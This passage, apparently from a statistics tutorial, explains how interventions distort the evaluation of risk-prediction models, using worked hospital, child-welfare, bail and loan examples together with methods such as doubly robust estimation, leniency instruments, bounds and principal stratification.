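| 50% | 28% | 13% |
| 88% | 18% | 11% |

In both groups, people with an 88 per cent baseline risk have a lower recorded risk than people with a 50 per cent baseline risk, because so many of the higher-risk people receive treatment. Two people with a 50 per cent baseline risk also have very different recorded risks if they belong to different groups.

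The researchers fitted two logistic regressions, a recorded-outcome model using Y for all cases and a baseline-risk model using only untreated cases. Fitting a model to untreated cases is valid here because only Z and A influence treatment, and the model includes both. The recorded-outcome model appeared better when tested against Y, but the baseline-risk model was better when tested against the true Y(0).

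With a weaker treatment that removed half the risk, the two models ranked cases about equally well, but the baseline-risk model was still better calibrated. The recorded-outcome model still underestimated the baseline risk of treated cases when the treatment decision was added as a predictor.

Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, derive a condition for choosing the wrong model. They consider a randomised trial in which an analyst calculates each model's AUROC separately for treated and untreated people and averages the two, weighting each by its share of the trial. For two models, the expected difference in this average is

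measured difference = (1 − α) · (true difference) + β · (c₁ − c₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the covariances between each model's ranking of people and the intervention's effect on them. Both 1 − α and β are positive and depend on the share of people treated and on how often the bad outcome occurs with and without the intervention. The effect of a helpful intervention is negative, so a model that gives high scores to the people who benefit most has a lower c. If that model is truly better, the second term reduces its measured advantage and can reverse it. Randomisation does not prevent this, because the treated group still contains averted cases.

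### Why it can be wrong to test only untreated people

An analyst could instead leave out everyone who received the intervention. The remaining people all have Y = Y(0), so none of them are averted cases. In a randomised trial, the untreated group resembles the treated group, so this method gives the right answer. With randomly assigned treatment, Pajouheshnia and colleagues recovered the correct ratio of 100 per cent and AUROC of 0.67. The main drawback was lower precision, because they lost half their sample.

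Outside a trial, untreated people often differ as a group from treated people. The first doctor left only patients 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10 untreated. A model that flagged only patients 5 and 6 would have perfect recall among these five, but it would miss four of the six patients who would die without treatment. The test measures Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y(0) = 1, D = 0), so it cannot show how the model performs on people like those the doctor treated.

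Testing a model only on untreated people can also make it look worse than it is. Coston and colleagues note that child-welfare workers are more likely to investigate a family when the alleged abuser has a history of abuse. These cases come with more information, so a model may judge their risk more accurately than it does for families with little history. Testing only on families who weren't investigated would then leave out the cases on which the model did best.

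Pajouheshnia and colleagues found a similar loss in a simulation where 95 per cent of people with a risk above 18 per cent received treatment. The untreated people were so alike in risk that the model's AUROC among them was only 0.60, compared with a true value of 0.67. The error was greater when the researchers added a strong risk factor that affected treatment but was missing from the data. Untreated people then had only 39 per cent as many bad outcomes as the model predicted. Keeping the treated people in the test gave 76 per cent, much closer to the true value of 100 per cent.

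van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, describe a real model that shows how treated and untreated people can differ. The PREDICT equations estimate the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease from the records of more than 400,000 New Zealanders. For one example of a woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, the estimated risk is 11 per cent. Changing only the entry for medication to "no" lowers it to 8 per cent. The drug is unlikely to be raising her risk. Doctors probably prescribed it to people who had already had high blood pressure, which the model did not include. A test on people who took no medication would therefore cover a healthier group, and good results there would not show that 8 per cent was the right figure for this woman if she stopped taking her tablets.

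### The Allegheny County study

Coston and colleagues also compared the methods on real data from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes a tool that gives the county's call workers one risk score based on hundreds of pieces of information. County guidelines strongly encourage workers to investigate the cases with the highest scores. If a similar tool underestimated the danger to a child, workers might be less likely to investigate.

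The study used more than 30,000 calls, each with over 1,000 facts about the call and the people involved, including the type of allegation, the worker's ratings of risk and danger, and county records on crime, child welfare and behavioural health. D = 1 meant an investigation, and Y = 1 meant that someone called the hotline about the case again within six months (a re-referral). *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) gives estimated re-referral rates for these data of 30 per cent without investigation and 20 per cent with it. About half the cases were investigated, and the recorded rate was 25 per cent.

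Some earlier studies predicted whether the authorities would place a child outside the home. Coston and colleagues could not use placement as their main outcome because it is recorded only for cases under investigation, so the records contain no information about the baseline outcome.

The researchers again built a recorded-outcome model and a baseline-risk model, this time using random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They tested both models in three ways. The third test used a doubly robust estimator to estimate how well each model predicted Y(0) for the whole population, including the families whom workers had investigated.

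| Test | Which model ranked cases better | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes for all cases | Recorded-outcome model | Baseline-risk model seemed to overstate risk |
| Uninvestigated cases only | About equal | Similar for both |
| Estimated baseline outcomes for all cases | Baseline-risk model | Recorded-outcome model understated risk |

An agency that tested the models against recorded outcomes would have chosen the recorded-outcome model, while one that tested them against estimated baseline outcomes would have seen little reason to prefer either. The baseline-risk model also appeared badly calibrated by race when tested against recorded outcomes, because Black families were more likely to receive interventions that lowered their risk. When tested against estimated baseline outcomes, it was well calibrated for both Black and White families.

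The researchers could not check the third test against the truth because Y(0) was missing for every investigated family, so they compared the models' scores with social workers' later decisions. After an investigation, social workers may offer a family services or, in the most serious cases, place a child outside the home. If they judge danger well, risk should be lowest among the families they did not investigate and highest among the children they placed. The baseline-risk model's scores followed this order, but the recorded-outcome model gave high scores to more of the uninvestigated cases than of any other group.

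This difference could affect which children get help. Suppose workers investigated the half of cases with the highest scores, which was about the share they investigated at the time. The baseline-risk model would have selected 73 per cent of the cases that ended in placement. The recorded-outcome model would have selected just over half of them, little better than choosing cases at random. The gap was even larger for families who later accepted services.

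Coston and colleagues also measured how well each model's re-referral scores ranked cases by these later decisions.

| AUROC for predicting | Recorded-outcome model | Baseline-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Placement outside the home | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Acceptance for services | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The 95 per cent intervals for placement were 0.46 to 0.49 and 0.61 to 0.63, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The recorded-outcome model did worse than random guessing on both tasks. It gave low scores to the kinds of families that interventions had helped, who were often the ones social workers considered most at risk.

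These comparisons support the third test, but they depend on the social workers' judgement. If workers were too quick to remove children from certain kinds of families, a model could match their decisions by repeating the same mistake. Placement is also a different outcome from re-referral, so even an excellent model of re-referral might predict placement only moderately well.

The baseline-risk model and the third test share a more basic weakness. Both assume unconfoundedness, which means that among families with the same recorded characteristics, the decision to investigate is unrelated to the risk without an investigation. Coston and colleagues consider this plausible because the data include most of the information workers use, but they acknowledge that nobody can test it. If a worker investigated because of fear in a caller's voice and didn't record it, the uninvestigated families would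 be safer than investigated families with the same records. The model would then underestimate the baseline risk, and the test could miss the error because it would estimate Y(0) from the same uninvestigated families.

Re-referral is also an imperfect measure of harm. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes future harm to children as the real target of the county's risk models, and re-referral as one way to measure it. Some harm never leads to a call, and some calls concern children who are safe. An investigation might also make teachers or doctors watch a family more closely, which could lead to more calls even if the danger to the child hasn't changed. Using Y(0) instead of Y corrects for the decision's effect on re-referral, but re-referral is still an imperfect measure of harm.

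### Signs of the problem in a validation report

Reporting guidelines offer only partial protection. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), part of an update to the TRIPOD guideline, asks researchers to state which decision a model should support and, if relevant, to report treatments given between the prediction and the outcome. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 18 questions for judging how a model was evaluated, but none specifically mentions treatment after the prediction. A study could therefore do well on all 18 and still have tested its model against the wrong outcome. *From algorithms to action* makes a similar criticism of cancer research, where a model can pass validation and still harm patients when doctors use it to choose treatments.

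Several signs should make a reader suspicious:

- The report recommends the model for deciding whom to treat but defines the outcome only as, say, "death within a year", without stating which treatment the prediction assumes.
- It does not state how many people received treatment between the prediction and the outcome. Pajouheshnia and colleagues cite a review of cardiovascular models which found that very few validation studies reported this.
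- A model built on untreated people seems to overstate risk in a group where treatment is common, especially at the highest scores. The model may really be wrong, but averted cases would produce the same pattern.
- The researchers tested the model only on people who received one of the options. van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on heart-lung bypass machines. All 58 included only patients who had received this treatment, yet 11 gave deciding whether to start it as their main aim.
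- A known danger appears to protect people, as asthma did in the pneumonia data, or an effective treatment appears to harm them.
- The researchers adjusted the scores to match recent outcomes without checking whether treatment had changed.

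## Estimating outcomes under the decision not taken

To train or test a model of baseline risk, an agency has to estimate E[Y(0)] for everyone, including people who received the intervention. This average has two parts:

E[Y(0)] = Pr(D = 0) · E[Y | D = 0] + Pr(D = 1) · E[Y(0) | D = 1]

The records give everything needed to estimate E[Y(0)], the average risk if no one were treated, except the risk that treated people would have faced without treatment. Random assignment lets analysts estimate that missing risk with the fewest assumptions. Without it, they can assume that the recorded information accounts for the decision, use differences between decision-makers, or make weaker assumptions and accept a range instead of a single figure. The same methods give E[Y(1)] if we swap the two decisions.

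An invented hospital with 1,000 patients will serve to compare the methods. Y = 1 again means death.

| Condition | Patients | Treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 300 | 100 | 50 |
| Mild | 600 | 120 | 480 | 48 |
| Total | 1,000 | 420 | 580 | 98 |

Suppose half of all severe patients and a tenth of all mild patients would die without treatment, though the hospital does not know this. The true value of E[Y(0)] is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26 per cent. The death rate among untreated patients is only 98/580, or 16.9 per cent, because doctors treated most of the severe cases.

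### Randomised decisions

If the hospital had tossed a coin for each patient, the decision would be independent of both potential outcomes. Treated and untreated patients would face the same average risk without treatment, so

E[Y(0)] = E[Y | D = 0]

On average, the coin would leave 200 severe and 300 mild patients untreated. About 100 + 30 = 130 of these 500 would die, or 26 per cent. Because of chance, a 95 per cent interval from a trial of this size would run from roughly 22 to 30 per cent.

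Randomisation can fail. Doctors may override the coin for patients they worry about, or the hospital may lose track of more patients in one group than in the other. Comparing the groups' ages, test results and other characteristics from before the decision can reveal some of these problems. A large imbalance suggests that something other than the coin influenced who got treatment, but the comparison can't detect an imbalance in characteristics nobody recorded.

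Courts are unlikely to choose at random whom to jail. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) instead analysed a trial that randomised whether a judge saw a computer's recommendation. The judge still made the decision.

### Decisions that the records can explain

A hospital could also hold a lottery with unequal odds, treating 75 per cent of severe cases and 20 per cent of mild ones, as in the table. The treated group would be sicker overall, but within each condition the treated and untreated patients would be alike. Unconfoundedness, which the Allegheny County study also relied on, means that D is independent of the potential outcomes given X, as if doctors' ordinary decisions had been made by such a lottery.

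The method also requires overlap. To estimate E[Y(0)], every kind of patient must have some chance of going untreated, so Pr(D = 0 | X) must be above zero. With both assumptions,

E[Y(0)] = E[ E(Y(0) | X) ]

= E[ E(Y(0) | X, D = 0) ]

= E[ E(Y | X, D = 0) ]

The first line averages the risk within each group and then over the groups. Unconfoundedness gives the second line, because untreated patients in a group have the same average Y(0) as the rest of the group. Consistency gives the third, because an untreated patient's recorded outcome is Y(0). Overlap ensures that each group has untreated patients whose outcomes can be averaged.

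For the invented hospital, the inner averages are 50/100 for severe patients and 48/480 for mild ones. Weighting each average by its group's share of all patients, treated and untreated, gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26, or 26 per cent.

Inverse weighting gets the same answer by modelling the decision instead of the outcome:

E[Y(0)] = E[ 1(D = 0) · Y / Pr(D = 0 | X) ]

The symbol 1(D = 0) equals 1 for untreated patients and 0 for treated ones. Only a quarter of severe patients went untreated, so each one represents four severe patients, while each untreated mild patient represents 1.25 mild patients. The 50 severe and 48 mild deaths therefore count as 50 × 4 + 48 × 1.25 = 260 deaths per 1,000 patients, again 26 per cent.

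With two groups, both calculations are easy. With hundreds of characteristics, few patients share the same X, and analysts need statistical models that could be wrong. The doubly robust estimator combines a model of the outcome with a model of the decision. Let m(X) be the predicted risk without treatment and p(X) the predicted chance of going untreated. The estimate is the average over all patients of

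m(X) + 1(D = 0) · (Y − m(X)) / p(X)

This starts with the outcome model's prediction and then corrects it using the errors seen among untreated patients, with the same weights as before.

Suppose the outcome model leaves out severity and predicts a 16.9 per cent risk for everyone. It then predicts 16.9 deaths among the 100 untreated severe patients, but 50 occurred, an excess of 33.1. It predicts 81.1 deaths among the 480 untreated mild patients, but 48 occurred, a shortfall of 33.1. Weighting the severe patients by 4 and the mild patients by 1.25 gives a correction of 33.1 × 4 − 33.1 × 1.25 = 91 deaths per 1,000 patients, or 9.1 percentage points. Adding this to the predicted 16.9 per cent gives an estimated risk of 26 per cent.

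If instead the decision model omits severity, it gives every patient a 58 per cent chance of going untreated. The weights are then wrong, but a correct outcome model has no average error in either group, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 26 per cent.

| | Outcome model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models correct | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Outcome model ignores severity | 16.9% | 26% | 26% |
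| Decision model ignores severity | 26% | 16.9% | 26% |
| Both ignore severity | 16.9% | 16.9% | 16.9% |

The estimator also helps when both models are slightly wrong, because its error depends roughly on the product of their errors. Analysts usually fit the two models on one part of the data and apply them to another, so that a model does not seem accurate just because it was fitted to the same cases.

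Coston and colleagues used this approach to test models against estimated baseline outcomes in Allegheny County. To estimate recall, an analyst sums the expression above over the people a model flags and divides by its sum over everyone. A model that flagged every severe patient in the invented hospital would have a recall of 200/260, or 77 per cent. Testing it on untreated patients alone would give 50/98, or 51 per cent.

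### When the records fall short

Failures of overlap often show in the data. If only one of the 400 severe patients had gone untreated, that patient would stand in for all 400, and the estimate would be low or high depending on whether they died. Very large weights are therefore a warning. If all 400 had been treated, an outcome model could still produce an estimate for severe patients without treatment, but only by extrapolating from mild ones. Coston and colleagues suggest removing cases in which the decision is nearly certain, since a forecast is unlikely to change it. The result then applies only to the remaining cases.

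Unconfoundedness, as in the hotline study, has no such test. If doctors treated frail-looking patients more often but did not record the frailty, even the doubly robust estimate of E[Y(0)] would be too low, because both of its models would omit frailty.

Sometimes neither assumption is believable. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) describes data on patients who were already taking a treatment when the study began. The data supported neither unconfoundedness nor overlap for long-term treatment, so the researchers avoided weighting. They tested their predictions by assuming that their own estimates of the treatment's effect were correct, and they acknowledge that a less circular test is still hard to find.

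A model may also be used in a hospital with different patients. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate how a model will perform there before anyone has recorded outcomes. They multiply each patient's usual weight by how common that kind of patient is in the new hospital, divided by how common it is in the old one. If 70 per cent of patients were severe in the new hospital and 40 per cent in the old one, each untreated severe patient in the invented records would count as 4 × 0.7/0.4 = 7 patients, and each untreated mild patient as 1.25 × 0.3/0.6 = 0.625. The estimated baseline risk would be (50 × 7 + 48 × 0.625)/1,000 = 38 per cent.

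To measure a model's performance, Ulichney and Coston use the size of the model's error in each case as the outcome, instead of death. In tests on intensive-care records, their estimator tracked the true error more closely than methods that corrected only for the missing outcomes or only for the change in patients. It also assumes that patients with the same characteristics face the same risk in both hospitals, which nobody can test directly without outcomes from the new hospital.

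### Decisions that hide an outcome

A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. If D = 1 means refusal and Y = 1 means default, Y(0) is missing for every refused applicant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gave this problem its name in machine learning. Medical researchers had long studied a similar problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease.

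A hospital records whether a treated patient died, but that outcome is Y(1), and the forecast was about Y(0). A refused loan leaves a blank in the records, whereas a treated patient's record looks complete, so it is easier to mistake Y(1) for Y(0). In both cases, Y(0) is unknown for everyone with D = 1, and the same methods can estimate it. The hospital also needs the average of Y(1) to find out whether its treatment works, but the bank has no use for that average because a refused applicant has no loan to default on.

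Bail can involve either kind of gap. A jailed defendant cannot miss a court date, so we cannot observe whether they would have appeared if released. But jail may also change whether someone later keeps a job or commits another crime. Liu and colleagues point out that arguments about whether cash bail "punishes the poor" or deters particular people are usually about outcomes that jail may change. Such arguments often concern what would have happened to the same person under each decision, so evaluating them requires knowing both of that person's potential outcomes.

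Selective labels can be hard to correct even when the records include everything the decision-makers knew. Experts often agree, and if every doctor tests or every bank refuses a certain kind of person, there is no overlap, because the records include nobody of that kind who received the other decision. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using that agreement to fill in missing outcomes. If many experts would reject a case, the method assigns it the outcome that their rejection implies. This could make good use of expertise, but it would also copy any mistake that all the experts share.

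A model may also have less information than the person who made the decision. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines models that use electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to detect heart attacks and related conditions. Doctors use the recording and other clinical information to decide who gets the confirming test. Among patients with similar recordings, those who were tested may therefore differ in risk from those who were not. If the hospital's records include the other information, analysts can use it to correct for this selection, even though the model's only input will be the recording.

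### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Defendants often get whichever judge is on duty, and some judges release more people than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues use these differences in a method called contraction, which compares an algorithm with human decision-makers even when the humans know things that aren't in the records.

Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants, assigned at random. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear in court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 fail to appear. An analyst takes the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known, and simulates jailing the ten with the highest risk predicted by the algorithm. If six of those ten had failed to appear, 12 failures remain among the other 80. The algorithm therefore results in three fewer failures than the strict judge's decisions, with the same number of people released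 from a similar caseload.

The comparison works only for release rates up to that of the most lenient judge, because nobody knows what would have happened to the ten people that judge jailed. It also tests a mixed system, in which the lenient judge chooses ten people to jail and the algorithm chooses ten more. Contraction would report 12 failures to appear for this system. On its own, the algorithm might have released four of the judge's ten and jailed four other people instead. If two of those four others had failed to appear after the judge released them, jailing them would leave ten known failures. Between zero and four of the people released in their place, whose outcomes are missing, would also have failed to appear, so the algorithm's true total could be from 10 to 14.

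Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, criticize contraction more generally for reporting a single value from the range that the data allow. In this example the algorithm would beat the strict judge even at 14, but with a smaller lead or more missing outcomes, either could do better.

### The New York bail study

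Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using differences between judges among other methods. They trained an algorithm to predict what defendants would do if released and compared its choices with the judges'. In one policy simulation, following the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. All categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities in jailing could fall at the same time.

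These are large gains, but the simulations depend on more than random assignment. A policy that jails 41.9 per cent fewer people must release many whom judges had jailed, and the data don't include what those defendants would have done if released. If judges had noticed something worrying about them in court, they would be more likely to fail to appear than released defendants with the same records, and the simulation would underestimate how many would do so. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with different assumptions about how much more often jailed defendants would have failed to appear.

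Judges may also have aims other than preventing the outcome that the algorithm predicts. A later study of New York by the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) gives the example of a judge who is more lenient towards young defendants or those with unusual family circumstances. Such a judge might deliberately release a risky 18-year-old, which would look like a mistake in a comparison based only on risk. The falls in violent crime and racial disparities address two versions of this objection, but a judge could have other, unmeasured reasons for leniency.

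The simulations also assume that the algorithm's choices take effect, but in practice judges usually have the final say. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When overriding it, 90 per cent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of them chose no better than at random. This supports the idea that prediction errors are common among judges, but it also suggests that a real programme would achieve less than the simulations if judges often overrode the algorithm.

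### Leniency as an instrument

Researchers can also use judges' leniency to estimate the effect of a decision. Suppose a strict judge jails 40 per cent of defendants before trial and a lenient one jails 20 per cent. A year later, 33 per cent of the strict judge's defendants are unemployed, compared with 30 per cent of the lenient judge's. The estimated effect of jail on unemployment is

(E[Y | strict] − E[Y | lenient]) / (Pr(D = 1 | strict) − Pr(D = 1 | lenient)) = 0.03/0.20 = 0.15

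For every 100 defendants, the strict judge jails 20 more than the lenient judge, and three more end up unemployed. If jail is the only reason for the difference in unemployment, it raised the unemployment rate of those 20 people by 15 percentage points. The judge is what economists call an instrument, something that affects the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome.

*Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) explains the method using American patent examiners. Start-ups with better scientists tend to file stronger applications, and they would probably produce more inventions later even if the patent office turned them down. Comparing successful and unsuccessful applicants therefore exaggerates the benefit of a patent. Comparing applicants who happened to get a lenient examiner with those who got a tough one avoids this problem.

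Several conditions have to hold. Assignment must be effectively random, though perhaps only within certain groups, such as the applications sent to one specialist unit of the patent office. The examiner must affect later inventions only by granting or refusing the patent. This condition fails if generous examiners also give firms useful advice. If the effect differs between people, the simple interpretation also requires that a strict judge would jail everyone a lenient judge would jail. Economists call this condition monotonicity, and it concerns the judges' decisions, not the effect of jail on defendants.

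Rambachan and colleagues consider that last condition particularly doubtful for human decision-makers. One judge may be harsh on drug offences and another on violence, so neither is stricter with everybody. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues use a weaker condition, average monotonicity, and show how to test it. Under this condition, the judges who would jail a given person are stricter on average than those who would not. Even when the conditions hold, the estimate applies only to people whose treatment depends on which judge they get, which excludes anyone whom every judge would jail.

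Measuring leniency causes another problem when there are many decision-makers with few cases each. If an examiner handles five applications and grants one from an excellent firm, that grant adds 20 percentage points to the examiner's measured leniency. The measure then partly reflects the firm's quality, a source of bias that the method is meant to remove. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend calculating leniency for each case from only the examiner's other cases.

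Their rule of thumb uses the F statistic, which measures how strongly assignment predicts the decision. With the usual estimator, the remaining bias is about 1/F of the bias in a simple comparison of treated and untreated people, so an F of 5 leaves about a fifth of it. When they reanalysed an earlier study with their preferred estimator, patents still led to more applications, approvals and citations, but the size and precision of the estimates changed.

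*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses judge assignment to train a classifier on selectively labelled data, whereas earlier work had mostly used it to evaluate existing classifiers.

### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski showed how much we can learn without assuming anything about why people received treatment. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, so we can calculate E[Y(0)] with each of these values in place of the missing term:

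Pr(Y = 1, D = 0) ≤ E[Y(0)] ≤ Pr(Y = 1, D = 0) + Pr(D = 1)

In the invented hospital, 98 untreated patients died, and it is unknown how many of the 420 treated patients would have died without treatment. If none would have, E[Y(0)] is 98/1,000, or 9.8 per cent. If all would have, it is 518/1,000, or 51.8 per cent. This range contains the true value of 26 per cent and many other values.

The width of the range equals the share of people treated, 42 per cent here. Data on a million more patients would not narrow it if doctors continued to treat the same proportion. The bounds for the average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], are always 100 percentage points apart and include zero, so without further assumptions we cannot tell from the records whether a treatment helps or harms on average.

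Randomly assigning cases to decision-makers can narrow the range. The lenient judge released 90 of 100 defendants and 18 failed to appear, so between 18 and 28 per cent of all defendants would fail to appear if released. The strict judge released 80 of 100 and 15 failed to appear, which gives a range of 15 to 35 per cent. Since both judges saw similar defendants, the true figure must lie in both ranges, which leaves 18 to 28 per cent. If two judges' ranges did not overlap, and chance could not explain the gap, then either assignment was not random or the judges affected outcomes in some other way.

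A judge who released almost everyone would give a very narrow range. Where no such judge exists, some researchers extend the trend seen across judges to predict what would happen if everyone were released. This can produce a single figure, but it assumes that the trend continues among the people whom even the most lenient judge jails.

Bounds can also apply to a model's accuracy or to the fairness of its decisions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the best combinations of accuracy and fairness an algorithm could achieve. The paper derives ranges for these combinations when judges see information that the algorithm lacks. It obtains single values only by assuming both unconfoundedness and overlap.

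### How much hidden confounding would matter

Worst-case bounds allow for the possibility that every treated patient would have died without treatment, which is rarely plausible. Unconfoundedness assumes no hidden differences between treated and untreated patients with the same records. Sensitivity analysis covers the possibilities in between.

Rambachan and colleagues define the hidden difference at each value of X as

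δ(X) = Pr(Y(0) = 1 | D = 1, X) − Pr(Y(0) = 1 | D = 0, X)

The baseline risk is then

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, D = 0] + Pr(D = 1 | X) · δ(X)

Setting δ to zero gives the estimate under unconfoundedness, and letting it take any possible value gives Manski's bounds. An analyst can also make an assumption between these extremes, such as that the baseline risk of treated people is at most Γ times that of untreated people with the same records. In the invented hospital, Γ = 1.5 means that at most 75 per cent of treated severe patients and at most 15 per cent of treated mild patients would have died without treatment.

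| Assumed baseline risk of treated patients, compared with untreated patients in the same condition | Possible values of E[Y(0)] |
|---|---|
| The same | 26% |
| Between the same and 1.5 times as high | 26–34% |
| Between the same and twice as high | 26–42% |
| Between two-thirds and 1.5 times as high | 21–34% |
| Anything | 10–52% |

An analyst can also calculate how large the hidden difference would have to be to change a conclusion. Suppose the hospital would expand its treatment programme if the baseline risk were above 30 per cent. The estimate of 26 per cent is below that threshold, but the risk would reach 30 per cent if treated patients were about 1.25 times as likely to die without treatment as untreated patients in the same condition. A difference of that size could easily arise if doctors choose patients for treatment partly because those patients look frail, so the hospital should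 not rely on the 26 per cent estimate.

Rambachan and colleagues applied this approach to personal loans at a large Australian bank. In an analysis that ignored hidden confounding, a credit score appeared more accurate for people with higher incomes. The researchers calculated how much confounding would remove this difference, so that readers could judge whether that amount was plausible. Changing the assumption about confounding also considerably changed which applicants the models classed as low-risk, which could affect who gets a loan.

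Older methods of sensitivity analysis, including Paul Rosenbaum's, limit how strongly a hidden factor could have affected the decision. Rambachan and colleagues argue that such limits are hard to set when the decision-maker was a judge or doctor whose reasoning nobody recorded. It may be easier to judge how much riskier refused applicants are than approved ones, and the researchers show how to convert the older limits into this form.

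Related outcomes can help set limits on the unobserved one. A bank may not know whether a refused applicant would have defaulted on a mortgage, but it may know whether they defaulted on a credit card. If card defaults are as informative about mortgage defaults among refused applicants as among approved ones, they narrow the possible range for the refused applicants' mortgage default rate. This assumption could fail too, for example if a refusal left someone short of money and caused them to miss card payments.

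Some decisions lack even these sources. After a cardiac arrest, doctors' forecasts of recovery influence treatment, which affects whether the patient has a chance to recover. The decision may also depend on bedside observations that are not recorded in any database. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) therefore uses standard accuracy measures where the outcome is certain, and asks experts to guess what would have happened in the remaining cases. The guesses draw on clinical knowledge that statistical bounds leave out, but if the experts share the treating doctors' pessimism about certain patients, a model that repeats this pessimism will appear accurate.

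## Finding the people the decision would not affect

The average effect of a decision does not show how many people it affects, because harm to some people can cancel out benefit to others. If detention before trial lowers the share of arrestees who commit a new crime from 58 to 42 per cent, it might make no difference to 84 per cent of arrestees, or it might change the outcome for all of them.

Principal stratification groups people by their potential outcomes and lets analysts work out which of these possibilities fit the data. Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced the term in 2002 while working on a different problem, how to compare people on something that happens after treatment begins.

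### Why it fails to match people on a later measurement

In *Dealing with Multivariate Outcomes in Studies for Causal Effects*, Rubin (2007) uses an invented trial of a new fertiliser to explain the problem. Researchers randomly assign the old or new fertiliser to plots, then record how many plants grow and how much each plot yields.

| Share of plots | Plants with old fertiliser | Plants with new fertiliser | Yield with either |
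|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Half | 3 | 4 | 12 |

The new fertiliser adds a plant to every plot and changes no plot's yield. To allow for the number of plants, a researcher might compare only plots that ended up with three. Among these, plots with the new fertiliser yield 10 and plots with the old one yield 12, so the new fertiliser appears to reduce yields by 2. But this compares poorer plots that needed the new fertiliser to reach three plants with better plots that reached three without it. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the fertiliser affects the number of plants. Ronald Fisher, who pioneered the design of experiments, recommended an adjustment of this kind in his textbook from 1935 onwards.

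Frangakis and Rubin solved this by matching on both potential values. Let S be any variable measured after treatment, such as the number of plants, with potential values S(0) and S(1). A principal stratum is a group whose members all have the same pair of values. Each row of the table is one stratum, and comparing the two fertilisers within a row gives the correct effect of zero. *Principal Stratification*, a set of lecture slides from Vanderbilt University, explains that this works because treatment cannot move anyone from one stratum to another, and because any comparison of potential outcomes within a stratum is a causal effect. The slides trace the basic idea to a 1986 paper by James Robins.

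### Patients who do not take the treatment

A main use of principal strata is in trials where some people don't take the treatment they are offered. Let Z = 1 mean that a patient is offered a drug and D = 1 mean that the patient takes it. Compliers take the drug only if it is offered, always-takers take it whether or not it is offered, never-takers don't take it in either case, and defiers take it only if it is not offered.

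In a hypothetical trial, nobody can get the drug without being offered it, so every patient is a complier or a never-taker. Sixty per cent of the patients offered the drug take it.

| Patients | Share who die |
|---|---|
| Offered the drug and took it | 15% |
| Offered the drug and refused it | 27.5% |
| All those offered the drug | 20% |
| All those not offered it | 26% |

Patients who took the drug had 12.5 fewer deaths per 100 than patients who refused it, but this difference may not be due to the drug alone, because people who take their medicine often differ from people who don't. In a cholesterol trial that Rubin describes, patients who took more of their placebo also had larger falls in cholesterol, probably because they were better at keeping to a diet and exercising.

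Suppose the offer can affect survival only by leading someone to take the drug, an assumption called the exclusion restriction. Never-takers then have a 27.5 per cent risk of death in both groups. Among 100 patients not offered the drug, about 40 are never-takers, of whom 11 die. The other 15 deaths occur among the 60 compliers, so their risk is 25 per cent. Compliers who are offered the drug have a 15 per cent risk, so the drug lowers their risk by 10 percentage points.

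Dividing the six-point difference in deaths by the 60-point difference in drug use gives the same answer. The same calculation applies to lenient and strict judges, where the compliers are defendants whom only the strict judge would jail. Ding and Lu (2016), in *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores*, consider the exclusion restriction plausible in double-blind trials. It is less plausible when patients know what they have been offered, since that knowledge could affect their health in ways other than by changing whether they take the drug.

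### Outcomes cut off by death

Death causes a harder problem when researchers want to measure something that only living people have. Rubin encountered this problem in the early 1990s as a consultant on a trial for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The trial was to use patients' lung capacity two years after treatment began as a measure of their quality of life, but many patients would be dead by then. Rubin (2006) explains the problem with invented figures in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*.

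| Stratum | Share of patients | Quality of life if treated | Quality of life if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| Survive only if treated | 40% | 600 | none |
| Survive only if untreated | 20% | none | 800 |
| Die either way | 20% | none | none |

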